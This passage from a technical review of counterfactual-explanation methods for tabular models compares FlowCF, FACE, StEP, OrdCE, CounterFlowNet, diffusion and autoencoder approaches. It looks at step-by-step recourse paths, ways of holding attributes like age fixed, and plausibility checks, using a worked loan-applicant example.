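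Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues (2024), in *TABCF*, measured this bias towards numerical features on the Adult census data. For DiCE, a gradient method that returns several different counterfactuals, 94% of the changes were to numerical features. TABCF searches the latent space of an autoencoder built for mixed data. The decoder passes a single category to the model but calculates gradients from the unrounded values, so small steps can add up to a change of category. The objective combines a penalty for missing the target with distances in both the original features and the latent space. TABCF changed numerical and categorical features about equally often on Adult, and found valid counterfactuals for 99% of people across five datasets. The paper left immutable attributes to future work.

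### Generating in one pass

All these methods start a new search for every applicant. One-pass generators instead use a network trained in advance to turn refused rows into approved ones. *DiCoFlex* (2025) uses a normalizing flow, a network that converts random noise into realistic data through reversible steps. Different noise gives different counterfactuals, so one pass can offer an applicant several options, and users can set constraints with each request. However, *DiCoFlex* reports that methods with a separate search sometimes change fewer features.

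In *FlowCF*, Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026) present a one-pass generator designed to make few changes. They assume that they can see only the model's decisions, not its scores or gradients, so they train a second network to imitate those decisions and use its gradients instead. The rest of the training has three stages.

The first stage learns where to move. FlowCF pairs each refused row $x_0$ with its 10 nearest rows among those the model approves. For each pair it takes points on the straight line between the refused row and the approved row $x_1$,

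$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1,$$

and trains a network, the flow, to predict the whole move $x_1-x_0$ from any such point. Categories can't move along a line, so for these the flow predicts the probability of each final category. An extra penalty applies when the imitation network would still refuse the result. Since the training penalizes squared errors, the numerical part tends towards an average of the ten moves. The end point is therefore usually a blend of approved customers and not any one of them.

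This move changes every feature. The second stage leaves the flow as it is and trains a gate, another network that assigns each feature a number $g$ between 0 and 1. If $F(x)$ is the row that the flow proposes, the counterfactual is

$$x'=(1-g)\odot x+g\odot F(x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. A gate of 0 keeps the person's own value and a gate of 1 accepts the flow's. Training penalizes refusals, the size of the changes, and the sum of the gates. That sum stands in for a count of changed features, which has no useful gradient. When FlowCF generates a counterfactual, it rounds each gate to 0 or 1, so a closed feature keeps its exact value.

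In the third stage, the gate stays fixed and the flow trains again through it, learning to make smaller changes to the features the gate leaves free to change. Another penalty keeps the flow close to what it learned in the first stage.

Suppose the flow proposes that the loan applicant earn 18 thousand more, be 9 years older, have held the account 2 years longer and have one fewer loan. If the gate lets only income and loans change, the counterfactual is a 24-year-old with a one-year-old account, an income of 48 thousand and one loan. Its score is 0.06, so the lender approves. The third stage could reduce the raise towards 16.8 thousand, the minimum needed for approval with one loan closed. The formula doesn't require the number of loans to be a whole number.

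A developer can make an attribute immutable by setting its gate to 0. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi point out that this enforces the restriction exactly, whereas a penalty would only discourage changes. A gate of 0 guarantees that age stays at 24, but changing the remaining features may not be enough for approval.

The evaluation compared FlowCF with six other methods on six datasets, explaining 1,000 refused or otherwise unfavorable cases from each dataset. Two of the datasets come from astronomy and contain only continuous measurements. The table gives averages over all six datasets, with the size of numerical changes in standard deviations.

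| Method | Valid | Categorical features changed | Numerical features changed | Average numerical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 86% | Not applicable | 100% | 1.11 |
| DiCE | 100% | 15% | 89% | 0.96 |
| REVISE | 72% | 17% | 99% | 0.82 |
| C-CHVAE | 90% | 20% | 100% | 0.76 |
| TABCF | 93% | 46% | 90% | 1.16 |
| DiCoFlex | 100% | 41% | 95% | 0.82 |
| FlowCF | 94% | 39% | 29% | 0.23 |

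FlowCF changed 29% of the numerical features, compared with 89% for the next best method, and it changed the fewest on all six datasets. Its numerical changes were also the smallest on every dataset, although on one astronomy dataset they were only slightly smaller than DiCE's (0.358 versus 0.363). Training and generation together took less than 35 seconds per dataset on a single graphics card.

FlowCF's advantage is smaller when categorical features are counted too. Adult has four numerical and eight categorical features. The reported percentages imply that FlowCF changed about one numerical and four categorical features per person, while DiCE changed about three features in total. On the other three datasets with categorical features, FlowCF changed fewer features overall than DiCE.

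Validity fell to 89% on bank marketing data and 84% on credit-card defaults. FlowCF never queries the real model when it generates a counterfactual, so it can't detect which ones fail. A lender could identify the failures by running each counterfactual through the model before showing it to anyone. The other measures in the table cover only valid counterfactuals, so a method's failures don't affect its scores for sparsity or size of change.

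Panagiotou and Ntoutsi report validity, sparsity and proximity, but no measure of plausibility. Pairing with real approved rows doesn't guarantee plausibility, because the gate combines part of the flow's proposal with part of the original person. In the loan example, the 48 thousand comes from customers who are on average nine years older, while the age and the year-old account are still the applicant's. The bank may have many 24-year-old customers with 48 thousand and a year-old account, or none at all, and FlowCF's results would look the same either way.

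## How is a step-by-step path to the target produced?

FlowCF's counterfactual gives the loan applicant an income of 48 thousand and one open loan, but doesn't show which to change first or what the applicant's record would look like halfway. Methods that return a trajectory also give the states in between. They may take these states from other customers' records, compute them one step at a time, or search for the order of actions that requires the least effort.

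### A route through other people's records

In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) argue that the nearest approved row can be a poor goal if the data contain hardly any people between it and the applicant. For example, a low-skilled mortgage applicant may be told to double their salary, which is hard to do without first gaining skills. FACE therefore looks for a chain of real rows from the applicant's row to an approved one, with each row similar to the one before.

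The algorithm builds a graph with one point for every row of training data and links any two rows that lie within a chosen distance of each other. In one version, a link between rows $x_i$ and $x_j$ costs

$$w_{ij}=-\log \hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\right)\cdot\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert,$$

where $\hat p$ estimates how common rows are at the midpoint of the link. A link of length 1 costs 0.69 where this density is 0.5 and 3.00 where it is 0.05, so a detour through common rows can be four times as long and still be cheaper. The user sets a minimum density and a minimum model confidence for the final row. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes in a network, then finds the cheapest route to any row that qualifies.

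Each point on the route is a different person. The loan applicant's route might look like this:

| Row | Age | Income | Account years | Open loans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 24 | 30 | 1 | 2 | −1.34 |
| Customer A | 31 | 33 | 2 | 2 | −0.71 |
| Customer B | 27 | 36 | 3 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Customer C | 34 | 39 | 4 | 1 | 0.61 |

Income and account age rise steadily, but the applicant would have to age seven years, grow four years younger and then age seven years again. To prevent this, FACE accepts a "conditions function" that removes forbidden links. Poyiadzi and colleagues give constraints on sex and age as examples and call knowledge of such constraints essential. A bank could store a graph with its general rules already applied, then remove more links for each applicant, such as those that involve a divorce the applicant doesn't want.

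A rule that age cannot fall deletes the link from customer A to customer B but keeps the seven-year jump from the applicant to customer A. Deleting every link between people of different ages keeps age at 24. The route can then pass only through other 24-year-olds, and a small dataset may not contain enough of them to reach an approved one. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial points and images of handwritten digits, so this problem didn't arise in their experiments.

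*Simple Steps to Success* later ran FACE on three tabular datasets. FACE found a route for 93% to 98% of people on Give Me Some Credit, 63% to 64% on the Adult census data and 45% to 54% on credit-card defaults, depending on the model. A low limit on the length of a link leaves many people without a route, while a high limit lets a route reach the target in a single step. On Give Me Some Credit, the successful routes averaged between 1.01 and 1.07 steps, so almost all of them had no intermediate state.

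Even a longer route doesn't determine the order of the changes, because several features can change along one link. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) therefore takes its end points from FACE and applies the changes in random order. Other papers change how the route is built. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) avoids linking the whole dataset by first finding a counterfactual and then building a small graph towards it. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) adds up the density along the whole path instead of checking midpoints.

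The same 2025 paper states the hypothesis behind FACE, which is that a counterfactual is actionable if a path through the training data leads to it. Age is a clear exception. If a bank has customers of every age, its data contains a dense path from 24 to 57, but a customer would need 33 years to follow it.

### A new direction after each step

*Simple Steps to Success* proposes its own method, StEP, which recommends a direction and waits to see what the person does. It needs only the training data and the model's predictions on those rows. After dividing the data into clusters, it computes a direction towards the approved rows in each cluster $\mathcal{X}_c$:

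$$d_c=\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{X}_c,\ f(x')=1}\alpha\big(\lVert x'-x\rVert\big)\,(x'-x).$$

The function $\alpha$ gives nearby customers more influence. If it is one over the squared distance, an approved customer at distance 1 exerts a pull of length 1, and one at distance 4 exerts a pull of length 0.25. Clusters are used because the average direction can point into the gap between two separate groups of approved customers, where the bank has no customers.

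The applicant chooses one of the directions, makes some changes and returns with a new row. StEP then recomputes the directions, and this repeats until the model approves the applicant. StEP ignores immutable features when it computes recourse. If the distance calculation also leaves out age, the directions move the 24-year-old towards the incomes of approved customers of every age, whether or not those incomes are usual at 24.

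In tests with three clusters, at least one direction led to approval for 89% to 100% of people, depending on the dataset and model. But on the Adult dataset, only 47% to 56% of the individual directions succeeded, so an applicant could easily pick one that doesn't lead to approval. The paths could also be long, averaging 15.9 steps for a logistic regression on Give Me Some Credit.

The same experiments added random errors to the numerical features to simulate people who follow the advice inaccurately. With errors half as large as the recommended step, the largest drop in the success rate was from 100% to 95%. But random errors partly cancel out over many steps, while someone who cannot raise their income will fall short at every step.

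### When one change makes the next one easier

In Naumann and Ntoutsi's example, reaching the same final row takes 22.5 or 27.5 units of effort, depending on the order of the actions. The totals differ because the method multiplies each action's basic effort by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the person's current state. For becoming a developer, living in the United States and having a degree each lower a factor from 1 to 0.5, and the method averages the two factors. The job therefore takes 75% of its basic effort after the move alone and 50% after both the move and the degree.

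An action can also have side effects. In the example, taking a bachelor's degree changes the person's age from 19 to 23, and the actions available on the Adult data include waiting for some years. In both cases, the person ages as a result of an action, which is more realistic than having a generator set the age.

Naumann and Ntoutsi search for plans with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate plans and repeatedly combines the better ones. It returned a median of seven plans per person on Adult and four on German credit records. For Adult, the designers had specified by hand that education makes capital gains easier, and no plan put education after capital gains. The search clearly used this relationship, but a wrong one would have affected the plans just as much.

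Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, estimate the relationships from data. Their method, OrdCE, uses a matrix whose entry $M_{ij}$ is the amount by which feature $j$ rises when feature $i$ rises by 1. If a plan requires a total change $a_k$ in the $k$-th feature on the list, the change that the person still has to make at that step is

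$$\Delta_k=a_k-\sum_{l<k}M_{lk}\,\Delta_l.$$

In one invented example, a plan raises job skill by 1 and income by 6, and each extra point of skill adds 6 to income. If the person raises skill first, they make a change of 1 and income rises by 6 as a result. If they raise income first, they have to make a change of 6 and then a further change of 1 to skill. Before any scaling of the features, the total change the person has to make is 1 in the first order and 7 in the second.

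Another example is less convincing. The plan adds 1 hour of work a day, 4 points of income and 3 points of health, and each extra hour of work lowers health by 0.5. If the person works longer first, they must then gain 3.5 points of health. Improving health first requires only 3, so OrdCE selects that order. But the calculation assumes that later steps don't change the results of earlier ones. If longer hours harm health whenever they begin, a person who improves their health first gains only 2.5 points overall and misses the target.

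OrdCE uses a mixed-integer solver to choose which features to change, by how much and in what order, all at once. Kanamori and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that fixes the changes first and orders them afterwards. For a neural network trained on FICO credit data, the average ordering cost was 0.84 with OrdCE and 3.05 with the simpler method. OrdCE also identifies steps whose order makes no difference, so that people don't delay a change needlessly.

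### CounterFlowNet

CounterFlowNet, the February 2026 method that changes one feature at a time, does not use relationships of this kind. At each step, a neural network samples a feature and then a new value for it, using probabilities that depend on the current row. The sequence ends when the method selects the option to stop or reaches a limit on the number of changes. The tests on mixed data split each numerical feature into 64 bands, and a new numerical value is always the center of a band.

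The final row receives a reward, which is a product of four terms:

$$R=R_v^{\lambda_v}\,R_d^{\lambda_d}\,R_p^{\lambda_p}\,R_s^{\lambda_s}.$$

- $R_v$ measures validity. It is $1-(\text{probability of original class}-\text{probability of target class})-0.1$, kept between 0 and 1. A row with probabilities of 70% and 30% gets 0.5.
- $R_d$ measures proximity and shrinks exponentially with the size of the numerical changes.
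- $R_p$ measures plausibility with the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data are around the row and around its neighbors.
- $R_s$ measures sparsity. With the weight used in the main Adult test, each categorical change after the first multiplies the reward by 0.45.

An invalid row can still earn a fairly high reward, because Furman and colleagues wanted the network to learn from near misses. The method therefore samples several candidates and can discard the invalid ones.

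Most optimization methods look for the single best row. CounterFlowNet is a generative flow network, which learns to produce each final row with a probability proportional to its reward. A row with a reward of 0.6 should appear twice as often as one with 0.3, which gives people a variety of good options. Training pushes every trajectory towards the balance

$$F(x_0)\prod_t P_F(a_t\mid s_t)=R(x')\prod_t P_B(a_t\mid s_{t+1}).$$

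Here $P_F$ is the probability of making each change, $P_B$ is the probability of undoing it when working backwards from the final row, and $F(x_0)$ is a learned total for the starting row. Furman and colleagues set $P_B$ to be uniform, so each change is equally likely to be undone first. Three changes can occur in six orders, which are equally likely if all six are permitted and training succeeds perfectly.

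The order is therefore arbitrary, and the changes need not make sense as a plan. One published counterfactual starts with a 25-year-old self-employed salesman who has a high-school diploma. He gains a professional degree, a federal government job and a spouse in the armed forces, but stays 25. His relationship in the household becomes "wife", although his sex remains male. The reward does not depend on how long the degree or the new job would take.

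Scoring the intermediate states does not by itself produce a workable plan. *No D_train* (Sun, Aoki and Wilson, 2024) uses reinforcement learning with a reward after every step. The reward measures the model's prediction and the distance from the original row, so an intermediate state can score well even if the person could never be in it.

### Masking forbidden changes

CounterFlowNet enforces rules by masking. Before each choice, it sets the score of every forbidden option to minus infinity, which reduces that option's probability to zero. The mask excludes immutable features, changes in a forbidden direction and features that have already changed. Without a rule for age, a counterfactual can require an impossible change, as in one published example on the Give Me Some Credit dataset that turns a 45-year-old borrower into a 21-year-old.

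A developer can add a mask after training. Furman and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset with three increasingly strict sets of rules. Set 1 fixes sex and race and stops age from falling. Set 2 also fixes native country and stops education from falling, and set 3 adds marital status to the fixed features. The table shows the results with masking only at generation time. A numerical feature counts as changed if it moves by more than 5% of its range.

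| Rules | Valid | Total numerical change | Numerical features changed | Categorical features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0.22 | 41% | 28% |
| Set 1 | 99% | 0.24 | 46% | 27% |
| Set 2 | 99% | 0.25 | 48% | 26% |
| Set 3 | 97% | 0.28 | 50% | 25% |

Validity stayed high, but the numerical changes grew by about a quarter as the model replaced forbidden categorical changes with numerical ones. Retraining with the strictest rules gave a validity of 99%, but the numerical change was even larger, at 0.33. The tests on mixed data used one random seed, so differences of one or two percentage points may be due to chance.

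None of the three sets holds age fixed, so the model can still increase a person's age. In a separate count on the Adult dataset, age accounted for 18.3% of CounterFlowNet's changes, second only to years of education. The experiment doesn't show how fixing age would affect validity.

### Actions that change several features

Changing one feature at a time also leaves the gap that Barocas and colleagues described between features and actions. Naggita, Walter and Blum (2025), in *Learning Actionable Counterfactual Explanations in Large State Spaces*, start from a list of actions that people recognize. Each action has a known cost and a vector $v_j$ of effects on the features. Eating a particular food, for instance, changes the intake of several nutrients at once. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and intercept $b$, an integer program chooses the cheapest set of actions that brings approval:

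$$\min\sum_j \text{cost}_j\,a_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\Big(x+\sum_j a_jv_j\Big)+b>0,\qquad a_j\in\{0,1\}.$$

The full version also lets the program subtract an action. That makes sense for dropping a food from a diet, but subtracting a two-year course would make the student two years younger.

Where each feature only has to pass a threshold, as in a health check, the task is to find the least demanding set of actions that meets all the failed requirements. A single action can meet several, as when a prescription might fix both blood pressure and cholesterol. Naggita and colleagues also train neural networks on records of people and their least demanding sets of actions. The trained network can recommend actions for new people without access to the classifier, but training it requires good past recommendations.

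With actions like these, age can change as a side effect. Suppose the loan applicant can pay off one loan in a year, or take a two-year evening course that leads to a raise of 6 thousand. The first action also makes the applicant and the account a year older, and the second makes them two years older. Adding both vectors to the factual gives a score of 0.18, enough for approval. Adding vectors works for nutrients, but here it counts three years even if the actions overlap. An applicant who repays the loan during the course finishes both in two years, with a score of −0.06, and the lender refuses.

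### People who stop partway

An applicant may complete only part of a plan because money runs out or they hope a smaller change will be enough. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhou, 2023) models this with an effort level $u$. Each numerical feature moves a fraction $u$ of the way to its recommended value, and each categorical feature changes to its recommended value with probability $u$. If the outcome is still a rejection, the applicant gets new advice based on their updated features and tries again.

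New advice may undo earlier advice. In one of Zhou's examples, a lender approves people with savings of $10,000 and debts of $1,000, and also people with savings of $40,000 and debts of $4,000. A gradient search directs an applicant with savings of $20,000 and debts of $2,000 towards the higher pair, and they get halfway, to $30,000 and $3,000. From there, the search directs them towards the lower pair, and going halfway returns them to where they started, so the cycle could repeat forever.

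Zhou proves that an exact search for the closest counterfactual avoids the problem if distance is the sum of absolute changes and the search breaks ties consistently. The recommended row remains the closest as the person moves towards it, so the advice stays the same. Choosing the nearest row from a fixed list has the same property. The proof assumes that the person moves only towards the recommended row, but an applicant who returns after a year is also a year older.

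In experiments with random forests, partial effort raised the total cost on Adult by up to 80% when simulated people chose at random among 20 options from two of the search methods. On German credit records, partial effort lowered the total cost for the same two methods. Their counterfactuals lay well past the threshold, so many people were approved before finishing. In most setups, smaller steps also increased the number of rounds more for women, non-white people and the other groups that Zhou treated as potentially disadvantaged than for other people.

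### Measuring progress towards a target

Trajectories can also help to judge what a person has already done. Clark, Small and colleagues (2023), in *TraCE*, compare each observed step with the direction of a counterfactual and give it a score from −1 to 1:

$$S=\lambda R_1+(1-\lambda)R_2.$$

$R_1$ is the cosine of the angle between the actual change and the desired one. $R_2$ depends on how far the person went, and equals 1 if they stopped at the point on their line of travel nearest to the target. In its tests, TraCE sets $\lambda$ to 0.9, so direction matters more than distance.

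Suppose the loan applicant's target is one fewer loan and 12 thousand more in income, and each change equals one typical spread among customers. Closing a loan without getting a raise scores 0.74, while taking out another loan instead scores −0.54.

Clark and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 intensive-care stays, half ending in discharge home and half in death. They scored each change in a patient's condition by comparing it with counterfactuals for both outcomes. The average score was 0.082 for patients who went home and −0.030 for those who died. The gap was statistically significant but smaller than the standard deviation of 0.137 among patients who went home, so an average score is weak evidence about any one patient. Scores for individual steps may be more useful. In one example, these scores pointed towards recovery early in the stay, while the classifier's probabilities barely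 moved until discharge.

The hospital analysis left out static features that did not differ between the patient and the counterfactual. A patient's age hardly changes during a hospital stay, but a loan applicant may grow years older while following a plan. If the target fixed the applicant's age at 24 and the score included age, each birthday would count as a move away from the target.

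## How is an attribute held fixed during generation, and what goes wrong?

A developer who wants the loan applicant to stay 24 can enforce this during the search, enforce it afterward, or discard every result with a different age. Each approach can produce a row with the right age, but the other values aren't always chosen to suit that age. The lender might then reject an applicant with those values, or the values might be inconsistent with each other.

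| Technique | How the attribute stays fixed | Does the fixed value influence the other features? |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing gradients | The search never moves it | Yes, at every step |
| Solver constraint | An equality sets its value | Yes, throughout |
| Blending during diffusion | A noisy copy of the original value replaces the generated one at every step | Yes, more strongly towards the end |
| Leaving it out and restoring it | A network generates only the other features, and the original value then completes the row | Only through training |
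| Overwriting at the end | The original value replaces the generated one in the finished row | No, they go with the generated value |
| Discarding violators | Only rows that already have the right value survive | Yes, because they came with that value |

### Freezing age, or restoring it afterwards

The nearest counterfactual for the loan applicant changed all four features and lay at a distance of 1.26. A gradient search can freeze age by setting its gradient to zero at every step. The other three features must then supply the whole 1.34 points, and the distance becomes

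$$\frac{1.34}{\sqrt{0.6^2+0.6^2+0.5^2}}=1.36.$$

The table compares this with a search that leaves age free and then puts the original value back.

| Method | Income (thousands) | Age | Account years | Open loans | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age free | +8.5 | +4.7 | +2.1 | −0.59 | 1.26 | 0.00 |
| Age frozen during the search | +9.9 | 0 | +2.5 | −0.69 | 1.36 | 0.00 |
| Age restored after the search | +8.5 | 0 | +2.1 | −0.59 | 1.17 | −0.19 |

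With age frozen, the applicant needs about 1.4 thousand more income than in the free search, plus slightly larger changes to the account and the loans. Restoring age after a free search appears to require less, but the lender would refuse the resulting row because it loses the 0.19 points that came from ageing. Another 3.8 thousand of income would make up for this, but the total raise would then be 12.3 thousand, compared with 9.9 thousand in the frozen search. Even the frozen search gives an unrealistic result, because the account ages by two and a half years while its owner stays 24.

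The damage grows with the gap between the generated age and the real one. Suppose a generator produces the finances of a typical 50-year-old customer and then restores the applicant's age, which lowers the score by 1.04. If the customer earns 36 thousand and has a 3-year-old account and two loans, the score falls from 0.40 to −0.64 and the lender refuses. If the customer earns 40 thousand and has a 25-year-old account and one loan, the score is still 4.46 after the age is restored and the lender approves, but the account is now a year older than the applicant. Running the finished row through the model would show the refusal but not the impossible account.

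### Gradients and solvers

Zeroing an attribute's gradient holds it fixed only if the search changes the features directly. REVISE changes a latent code instead, and one step in the code can change every feature the decoder produces. No single part of that step corresponds to age, so the search can't hold age fixed by setting one part to zero.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their Gaussian-process autoencoder by using the encoder to assess rows and not using the decoder to produce them. Their search looks for a change $\delta$ to the original row $x$ that minimizes

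$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2-\beta\log p\big(f_e(x+\delta)\big),$$

subject to the new row lying on the model's decision boundary. Here $f_e$ is the encoder, $p$ estimates how common a latent code is, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. Each update multiplies the gradient by a mask $M$, which is 0 for fixed features and 1 for the rest:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t-\text{step}\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\delta}\odot M,$$

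where $\mathcal{L}$ combines the objective with the boundary condition. The encoder receives the complete row, fixed age included, so the density term can favor incomes that are common together with that age. The original method of Wachter and colleagues has no such term. With age frozen, it still looks for a row that the model would approve at 24, but it pays no attention to whether other 24-year-olds have similar finances.

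An exact solver treats the fixed age as a constant from the start, so every candidate solution contains it. Like a gradient search, it doesn't account for plausibility unless the developer adds a rule, such as the outlier check that Khouna and colleagues tested. CounterFlowNet's masks also act early enough to influence the other changes, because each choice depends on a row that still contains the original age.

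### Building the fixed value into a generative model

A diffusion model learns to generate data by reversing a process that adds random noise to real rows over many steps. In *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025) add noise to a person's row and then remove it step by step, using the gradient of the lender's model to push the result towards approval. To pass gradients through categorical features, they replace each category with a set of weights that gradually concentrates on a single category.

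The simplest way to keep age fixed would be to paste the original value over the generated one. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can produce combinations unlike any in the data. They adapt a technique from image editing and blend the fixed features in at every step:

$$x_t=m\odot x_t^{\text{guided}}+(1-m)\odot x_t^{\text{noisy}}.$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for features that may change. For the others, the method adds noise to the person's original value, in the amount that suits the current step. Early on, the applicant's age of 24 might appear as 33 or 17, which gives the network only a rough indication. Near the end, the noisy age is close to 24, so the network can still adjust income and the other changeable features to match. At the last step, the exact value replaces the noisy copy.

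CounterNet, which trains a predictor and a counterfactual generator together, overwrites fixed features at the end instead. The diffusion paper compares the two methods on four datasets, with one feature fixed in each. One of its plausibility measures, IM2, compares how two autoencoders rebuild the counterfactual, and lower values are better. Fixing a feature raised CounterNet's IM2 on all four datasets, by 0.01 to 0.19, and changed the diffusion method's IM2 by at most 0.01. This is consistent with the warning about overwriting, but the methods differ in many other ways, and the paper reports no test of plain overwriting in the same diffusion model.

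Another option is to give the generator the list of fixed features as an input. *Flexible Counterfactual Explanations with Generative Models* (Hellemans, Algaba and colleagues, 2025) does this with a template that marks the features each person is willing to change. The generator receives the template together with the person's row and the target outcome. It trains on randomly chosen templates, so it can handle a new combination of fixed features without retraining. It can still alter a fixed feature, and the software resets any such change afterwards. Unlike in plain overwriting, the generator has been trained to reach the target with the features that the template leaves free.

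Hellemans and colleagues also used templates in a gradient search, resetting the fixed features after every step, which has much the same effect as zeroing their gradients. On four datasets covering heart disease, diabetes, staff departures and income, both kinds of method produced more valid counterfactuals with templates than without them. The advantage shrank as more features were allowed to change, as one would expect if it came from adapting to the restrictions. However, templates generally led to larger changes in the remaining features and, for the generative model, less variety among the counterfactuals.

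### Leaving attributes out of the network

*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) removes immutable attributes from the autoencoder. The encoder receives only the changeable features and the target outcome, and the decoder produces new values for those features. The software then inserts the person's original immutable values to complete the row.

This resembles overwriting, but it also happens during training, before the software calculates the losses for validity, distance and sparsity. If the completed row misses the target, the loss penalizes the network and training adjusts it. Overwriting only at the end doesn't allow this correction. Setting FlowCF's gate to 0 only after training has a similar weakness, because the flow's proposals for the other features don't change.

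However, the network in *FCx* never receives the immutable values, so two people with identical changeable features get proposals from the same distribution, even if they need different changes. Suppose a developer handled age this way in the loan model. If nothing else changes, a 24-year-old with the applicant's finances needs a raise of 26.8 thousand, but a 40-year-old with the same finances needs only 14 thousand. A network that receives the same input for both has to recommend too little to the 24-year-old or too much to the 40-year-old. The penalty for unusual rows doesn't correct this, because it applies to latent codes that contain no immutable attributes.

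Markou and colleagues give race as their example of an immutable attribute but treat age as a feature that may only increase. They add a penalty of $\max(0,\ \text{age}-\text{age}')$, which is zero unless the counterfactual makes the person younger. In the version trained with this penalty, only 74.9% of counterfactuals on the Adult census data obeyed the rule, and the rest made the person younger. On a newer and much larger census dataset, 91.0% obeyed it. The method guarantees feasibility only for the restored attributes, such as race, although the abstract describes it as "guaranteeing feasibility".

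### A 2021 count of violations

*MCCE* (Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues, 2021) measured how often existing generators changed attributes that should have stayed fixed. It tested them on 1,000 people with unfavorable predictions from each of two datasets. A neural network made the predictions, and most of the generators came from CARLA, a software library for comparing counterfactual methods. In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, age was the only fixed attribute. The table gives the results from the 2021 preprint, with validity calculated over the rows that each method returned.

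| Method | Age changed | Valid | Features changed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-CHVAE | 98% | 100% | 10.0 |
| FACE (two versions) | 98% | 100% | 8.6 |
| REVISE | 97% | 100% | 10.0 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 87% | 100% | 9.7 |
| DiCE | 13% | 100% | 1.6 |
| Solver of Ustun and colleagues | 0% | 9% | 1.2 |
| MCCE | 0% | 100% | 4.0 |

These figures partly reflect how the benchmark ran the methods. Both C-CHVAE and FACE can hold age fixed, so rates of 98% suggest that the benchmark ran them without that restriction. Redelmeier and colleagues also corrected an error in how CARLA calculated violations, and noticed that its code allowed race to change on the Adult data although the accompanying paper listed race as fixed.

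Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation in their Gaussian-process paper. They say that autoencoder methods can't guarantee fixed features because of uncertainty in the decoder. This fits REVISE well, since its decoder rebuilds the whole row. It doesn't fit C-CHVAE as designed, which they describe in their diffusion paper as conditioning on immutable features.

DiCE changed an average of 1.6 features out of 10, so choosing features at random would have changed age about 16% of the time. We therefore can't conclude from DiCE's low rate of changing age that it followed the restriction.

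The solver kept age fixed in every row it returned, but 91% of those rows did not receive a favorable prediction. It was designed for linear models, and the benchmark ran it on LIME's linear approximation of the neural network. A row that gets a favorable prediction from the approximation may not get one from the network itself, so the result is weak evidence about solvers that represent the model exactly.

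A violation rate also doesn't reflect the size of the changes, because a small change and a large one each count as one violation. For one 39-year-old man in the Adult data, C-CHVAE and REVISE both returned an age of 38, while the two versions of FACE returned 24 and 46. CRUDS, another autoencoder method, returned an age of 80 and 21 years of education instead of 13.

A rate of zero also does not mean that the rest of the row makes sense. Growing Spheres, a method that samples rows at increasing distances from the factual, kept a 40-year-old borrower's age unchanged but set their use of unsecured credit to −35, which is impossible because this value cannot be negative.

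### Discarding violators

Filtering works with any generator, but it can discard most of the candidates. If 98% of candidates change age and each draw is independent, a developer needs 50 candidates on average to find one that keeps the original age, and that one may not be valid.

Redelmeier and colleagues tested a simpler filter that, like the What-If Tool, returns a real person's row. It keeps the training rows that match the original person's fixed attributes and have a favorable prediction, then returns the one with the fewest changes, using distance to break ties. Because the row is real, its age and finances fit together, but the researchers consider the filter unsuitable in practice for privacy reasons.

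The filter's success depends heavily on how many rows it searches. The table shows how many of 100 people in each dataset received a valid counterfactual at different row counts. On Adult, both age and sex had to match.

| Rows searched | Adult | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 85 | 100 |
| All | 93 | 100 |

MCCE samples new rows that already have the required fixed values, and it found a valid counterfactual for everyone in this test even when trained on only 100 rows. But 100 rows contain very few people of any particular age, so they are weak evidence of what finances are usual at 24. MCCE's counterfactuals were also closer to the original rows. In the main benchmark on Adult, MCCE changed 2.3 features on average, while the filter changed 3.4.

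### The cost in valid counterfactuals

More recent results show how much harder the task is when age is fixed. Zhang and colleagues ran their Gaussian-process autoencoder and several other methods on Give Me Some Credit, first with every feature free and then with age fixed. The table shows the share of valid counterfactuals.

| Method | Every feature free | Age fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process autoencoder | 99% | 98% |
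| CounterNet | 97% | 90% |
| FACE | 86% | 75% |
| REVISE | 80% | 70% |
| C-CHVAE | 77% | 61% |
| Wachter and colleagues | 71% | 60% |

The autoencoder lost only one percentage point, and its average squared distance rose from 0.03 to 0.04. So most people in this dataset could reach the target without a change of age. The larger losses elsewhere probably come from the search methods and their settings, since other changes would have reached the target. CounterNet's seven-point loss is what one would expect from overwriting, but it trains its own predictor, so its figures apply to a different model.

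The figures for REVISE and C-CHVAE may even be too high. If these methods didn't always keep age fixed, as the paper warns, some of their valid counterfactuals may have relied on changing age.

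## How is the plausibility of a counterfactual measured?

A counterfactual can keep the applicant's age at 24 and still describe a customer unlike anyone the bank has seen. Researchers use five main checks to find such counterfactuals: distance to real cases, the local outlier factor, isolation forests, estimated probability and autoencoder reconstruction error.

Suppose the loan applicant closes both loans and earns 37 thousand, which gives a score of 0.01 and leads to approval. Five approved customers match this row in everything except income, and they earn 40, 41, 42, 43 and 44 thousand.

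### Distance and local density

The simplest check measures how far the counterfactual lies from the nearest real rows. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, average the distance to the five nearest training rows:

$$\text{closeness}(x')=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x'-x_{(i)}\rVert_1,\qquad k=5.$$

With $k=2$, the row at 37 thousand lies 3 and 4 thousand from its nearest neighbors, an average of 3.5.

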